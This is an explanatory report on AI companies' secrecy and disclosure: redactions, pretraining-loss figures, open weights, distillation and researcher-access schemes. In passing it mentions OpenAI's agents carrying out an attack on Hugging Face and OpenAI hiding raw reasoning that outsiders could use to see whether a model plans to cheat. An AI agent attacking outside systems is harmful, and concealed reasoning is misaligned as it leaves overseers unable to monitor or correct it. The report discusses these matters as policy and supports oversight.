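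Labels would have told readers of METR's November review why the evidence was missing, but readers still couldn't have checked it. An arbiter could have read the disputed passages and decided whether a less detailed version, such as a range instead of an exact figure, would protect the company well enough. The NSA's review scheme for cryptography papers had an appeals panel for similar disputes.

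The panel could only advise, but a useful arbiter for AI would need the power to overrule a company, enough expertise to recognise a real trade secret, strict confidentiality, and funding that didn't come from any party it judged. A government body might have the expertise and authority, but the government can be a party to the dispute, as it was over Anthropic's models in June. An independent panel would avoid that conflict of interest, though a company could reject its decisions unless a law or contract required it to accept them.

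An arbiter could concentrate on redactions that remove the main evidence for a conclusion about serious risk, since evaluators and companies agree about most redactions. It could sensibly start with investigations of major incidents. After a failure, the company has the strongest reason to limit what outsiders publish, and other developers need the details to avoid repeating it.

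## Commercial secrecy, open releases and academic research

Companies often have both safety and commercial reasons to keep a technical detail secret, as Anthropic did in November when it redacted much of METR's evidence about how fast its research was accelerating. Outsiders can't tell the motive from the secrecy alone, but a company's other behaviour offers some clues. A company that mainly worries about safety should be willing to share the information in confidence with people who could use it to reduce risk, even if they work for a competitor. It should also withhold flattering results as readily as embarrassing ones.

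### The retreat from technical detail

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the mix of text it was trained on. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, computing power, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason, though he expected safety to matter more later. Knowing GPT-4's size might have helped another company build a similar model, which OpenAI could see as both a commercial loss and a safety risk, but it wouldn't have helped anyone misuse GPT-4 itself.

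Other companies also disclose little. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that began at Stanford in 2023, scores developers out of 100 on what they reveal about how they build their main models and how people use them. The average was about 41 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before, but the two aren't strictly comparable because the researchers changed some of the questions and added new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all scored below average although they had published weights, which don't reveal what data went into a model.

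Google DeepMind, once known for publishing freely, has become more cautious too. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, summarises a Financial Times report from that April, which said that the company had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and that authors had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company was especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.

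A fixed six-month delay makes more sense for commercial reasons than for safety, because trade secrets go out of date much sooner than dangerous instructions do. A delay can also give developers time to fix a flaw, but it should then end when the flaw is fixed rather than on a set date.

Companies have also been slow to publish some safety results. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported in May 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests. Google had promised the Biden administration that it would publish reports on significant new models, but it hadn't clearly said when. It did eventually publish the information, so it probably didn't delay because the information was dangerous. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks.

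### Safety research that stays inside companies

The LessWrong essay examines whether companies also withhold useful safety research for commercial reasons, a practice its author calls "safety hoarding". The author looked up publication policies and asked current and former employees.

People who have worked at OpenAI have given different accounts of how much of its safety research it publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said it published most of its research relevant to existential risk. They may have been talking about different work, since French-Owen was mostly describing practical work on problems such as hate speech, self-harm and prompt injection. Gao also admitted to being unusually good at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance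 on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher said that research describing a problem was much harder to publish if it didn't offer a solution.

Two Anthropic researchers, asked about two years apart, described a freer system. One said the company's policy was to publish safety research even if that hurt it commercially, although it didn't publish everything. The other said researchers could generally publish what they liked but had to decide whether a paper was worth the effort.

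These accounts make it fairly clear that some safety research stays private, but not how much, because they come from a handful of people, some of them anonymous, and nobody has counted the unpublished projects. The author was much less confident about the reasons, and thought harmless ones probably explained most of the unpublished work. Writing a good paper takes time that a team could spend on its next project. Much safety work adapts known methods to a particular product, so it may not seem worth a paper. Some researchers also worry that models trained on papers about AI misbehaviour will learn to behave that way.

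However, companies have reasons to keep safety methods secret. One that sells its models as the safest would lose that advantage if everyone could copy its methods. Another might discover a safety technique that costs too much to use, then keep quiet to avoid criticism for not using it. The second case is more worrying because the public would not know that a safer model was possible.

The essay's best evidence that companies hoard safety knowledge comes from self-driving cars. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry in 2025, who regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. But self-driving companies have to show that their cars are safe before putting them on the road, which makes safety knowledge very valuable. AI developers face less pressure of this kind. If governments start requiring proof of safety before a model's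 release, AI companies may have more reason to hoard what they learn, unless the rules also require them to share it.

Companies already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the forum to tell each other about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. From what is public, the agreement doesn't seem to cover methods for making models safer, and it is unclear how binding it is. The essay suggests letting auditors read a company's unpublished safety research in confidence, so they could say whether the company was withholding something important without revealing it to competitors.

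### OpenAI's pretraining loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, though it admitted the figures would help its competitors. They appear in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −log p over a large body of text, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token that actually comes next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

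OpenAI measured its models' loss on some of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. The model that began producing OpenAI's major results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, and wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

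METR's staff used the data to estimate how quickly pretraining was improving. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than three years at the older rate and about five months at the newer one.

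Whether the faster rate will last therefore matters a lot. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) offered a simpler explanation for the jump. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and may then have solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, progress could slow again after it catches up. OpenAI's own account partly supports this explanation. It attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing and less to automation, although AI had already made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. The published figures didn't settle the question, but outsiders can use them to test their explanations.

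Microsoft soon followed, testing its MAI-2 Base model on the same data with OpenAI's permission and reporting a loss of 0.819, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, argued that Anthropic should publish its own figures because OpenAI's decision showed that they couldn't be very commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic might have to wait until 14 December because of the rules for companies that have just sold shares to the public. Such a delay would have been for legal reasons, with little to do with safety or competition.

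Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised OpenAI for sharing data that companies rarely release, but argued that loss was a poor basis for a limit by itself. It measures only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, including their scores on the version of Epoch AI's capability index that Anthropic uses internally:

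| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models and outside evaluators working inside companies. Anthropic has a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts, but anyone can check the objection about GPT-4.5 and o3 against the numbers.

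Kaplan also revealed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, some of them far fewer. The FRONTIER Act would apply to any company that trains even one model with more than that, so it could still cover Anthropic. But legislators who didn't know how little computing a leading model needs could easily set the threshold too high.

A loss curve shows competitors a company's progress but not its methods, so it is much safer to publish than the details Anthropic removed from METR's review, which concerned the causes of the speed-up. Companies could publish more measurements of this kind and still keep their methods private. Outsiders use such measurements. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that well-known forecasts overestimate the length of research task that AI can handle, based on figures from OpenAI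 and Google about their staff's use of AI. Naam used little data from Anthropic because it had released less.

### Why companies publish weights and why they stop

Giving away a model can make business sense even if it was expensive to train. A bank that doesn't have to pay a developer for each request has more to spend on the chips and servers that run the model. Economists call such products complements, because a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Chipmakers and cloud companies therefore gain from free models, whoever makes them. AI Central's *Cui Bono* adds the software company Palantir to the list. In July 2026 Palantir's chief executive attacked the pricing of closed models, and the company announced plans to build custom open-weight models with Nvidia for US government agencies.

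Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that publishing model weights didn't undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to AI models wasn't its business. Open releases can also help a company recruit researchers who want others to see and use their work.

Wide adoption brings further benefits, because outside developers build tools for a popular model and learn to work with it. The Manhattan Institute counts more than 151,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen, 2.6 times as many as from Meta's models. Licences may help explain the difference. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models came with one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

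These reasons weaken when the model itself becomes the product. A company that is behind loses little by giving its model away and may win users from the leader, but a company in the lead can charge for access. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that, for safety reasons, Meta would need to be careful about which models it made open. By then Meta was also spending enormous sums to catch up with the leading laboratories. Safety and commercial interest both gave Meta reason to keep its best models closed, so we can't tell from his statement alone which mattered more.

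*NTIA's Balanced Approach* (Venzke, 2024) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has warned companies against using temporary openness to gain power and against "open-washing", or exaggerating how open their AI is. Published weights offer some protection against the first tactic, since a company can't take back a model users have already downloaded. But it can stop publishing the weights of new versions, and a business that built its products on the old one must then pay for the successor or switch. Researchers who have spent years learning how one family of models works have the same problem.

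### How distillation affects what developers reveal

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by using distillation, which involves sending the model a huge number of requests and training another model on the answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. In September 2026 the NSA and other agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese laboratories have used fraudulent accounts to distill models and then released the resulting models as open weights.

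Microsoft and the other signatories of the July 2026 letter oppose broad limits on distillation. Developers also use distillation for ordinary purposes, such as making smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and academics use it, for example, to study which abilities a small model can learn from a large one. A broad ban could therefore harm people who aren't competing with anyone. AI Central notes that Anthropic favors stricter enforcement against distillation and tighter controls on chips, which would protect the money it has invested in its models.

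Fear of distillation also gives developers a reason to hide their models' reasoning, because another model can learn more from the steps towards an answer than from the answer alone. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. The raw reasoning is also some of the best evidence outsiders could have about whether a model is planning to cheat. In August 2026, OpenAI cited intellectual property when it cut most of the quoted reasoning from the public report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

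The Manhattan Institute thinks this fear is partly why leading laboratories don't release even their older models. Distillation is easier with the weights, because someone who has them can see the probability of every possible next token, while a closed interface may return only the chosen words. The company also can't cut off their access. But a competitor who can get past a company's account checks would usually prefer to copy its newest model, so distillation becomes a weaker reason for secrecy as a model ages. A company might still worry that releasing an old model would reveal design choices it still uses.

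### What academic researchers need

Some research needs only a model's answers. A political scientist can ask a closed model to sort newspaper articles by topic, and an economist can test whether it gives men and women different career advice. But researchers need the weights to shrink a model to run on a phone, merge it with another or trace how it reaches an answer. Fine-tuning doesn't always require the weights, because some companies let customers fine-tune closed models on the companies' servers, within limits the companies set.

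Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied this dependence in *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025). They examined more than 250 scientific publications that used open models in ways that required the weights, and identified seven kinds of use. The study shows that weights support a wide range of science. It can't measure what share of AI research depends on them, because the researchers selected papers that did. It also can't show how many of those papers needed a recent model rather than an old one.

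For some questions, the age of the model matters a great deal. *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) describes how interpretability researchers wanted to study models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced such models first but gave outsiders no access to their internal calculations, so researchers concentrated on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with open weights. The research went ahead, but because of OpenAI's secrecy, scientists learned about a different company's model.

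Bau and colleagues proposed a compromise called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing facility that Bau directs. A researcher writes a short program that might record the activity in one layer of a model, switch off part of it and compare the model's answers before and after. NDIF runs the program on its own servers, where the weights stay, and returns the results. It can monitor what researchers do and limit how much they download.

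Those limits are important because internal activity can reveal weights. Suppose one layer uses a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights to turn one list of numbers into another. A researcher who could choose the inputs freely could recover the whole grid with 4,096 of them, but the outputs would contain about 16.8 million numbers, as many as there are weights. Copying a whole model this way would mean downloading roughly as much data as the model contains, which an operator could easily notice. Someone who collected a smaller amount to train an imitation would be harder to catch.

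Researchers can also apply to a company's access programme, which typically provides free or discounted use of its models through an interface, or join a project under a confidentiality agreement. The arrangements differ in how much control they leave to the developer:

| Arrangement | What researchers can do | Who chooses them | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Study and alter the whole model, and keep a permanent copy | Nobody | Usually nobody, though a licence may restrict some uses |
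| Company access programme | Mostly send requests and study the answers | The company | Usually nobody directly, but the company can refuse or end access |
| Shared facility such as NDIF | Study and alter internal activity without copying the weights | The facility, perhaps with the developer's agreement | Depends on the developer's terms |
| Joint project under a confidentiality agreement | Sometimes use unreleased models and private data | The company and its partners | Often the company, at least for confidential material |

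Confidential projects allow the most interesting questions and often give the company the most say over the answers. A veto does particular harm to academics. A doctoral student who spends two years on a project and can't publish it may have nothing to show a future employer, while a company employee still gets paid. Universities could refuse agreements that let a company block findings, and accept a short review in which it can remove trade secrets. (Companies and professional evaluators have been arguing over similar terms.)

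A shared facility seems the best compromise for closed models, because it would let researchers study their internals without a company choosing every project. It would work only if developers supplied those models, which they have little commercial reason to do. Bau and colleagues want the US government to fund NDIF and set technical standards for this kind of access. Bau would benefit from that funding, and McGrath works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Their account of why researchers turned to DeepSeek is still persuasive, because nobody outside OpenAI could have done the same work on its models.

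### Exchanging antitrust relief for open releases

The Manhattan Institute's plan would give developers a reason to publish by offering them antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled, independently tested open releases. Leading laboratories have asked Congress for this protection so that they can cooperate against theft, distillation and other security threats. Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* credits the plan to Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer.

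The schedule would help researchers. American companies now release open models when it suits them, so a university can't plan a three-year project around the next one. The plan also retains testing before release, which should make it more acceptable to people who worry about irreversible mistakes.

But the bargain works only if companies badly want the antitrust exemption the government is offering. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials doubt one is necessary. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", or shutting out competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety and security.

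Just Security argues that the law isn't clear enough for company lawyers to let technical staff contact their counterparts at other companies about security. Lawfare, an online journal on law and national security, gives a possible example. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already released, perhaps because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

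The government could remove much of this uncertainty without asking companies for anything in return. In 2014 it issued a statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, and the Justice Department is reportedly considering updated guidance. A similar statement about AI could cover stolen weights and fraudulent accounts, which is most of what the Manhattan Institute's plan would protect. It would be less useful to companies that wanted to agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release models, because the 2014 statement doesn't cover such agreements. Those companies might accept stricter conditions in exchange for an exemption, but exempting agreements to delay products would also pose the greatest risk to customers.

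The Manhattan Institute wants the required releases to be good enough to beat Chinese models, safe enough to publish and no threat to their developers' intellectual property, but admits that few models may meet all three conditions. In early December, the leading Chinese open model was only about three months behind the best public closed models. To beat it, an American company would have to give away a model close to the one it was selling. If it released an older model instead, academics would still benefit, but businesses would have little reason to switch from Chinese models. A model could also fail its safety tests, which would delay the release schedule.

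*Position* (2025), a paper on access for researchers, proposes a weaker requirement, that leading laboratories release small versions of their models, capped at a fraction of the full size, after a delay. The paper argues that findings reliably carry over from small models to large ones. That is too optimistic for some questions, since researchers have found that different models can do the same task with different circuits, and a small model may not be capable enough to show the behaviour that worries people in a large one. But a company would give up much less by publishing a small model than by publishing its best. Academics could develop their methods on the small model, then ask to repeat the most important experiments on the full model through a facility such as NDIF.
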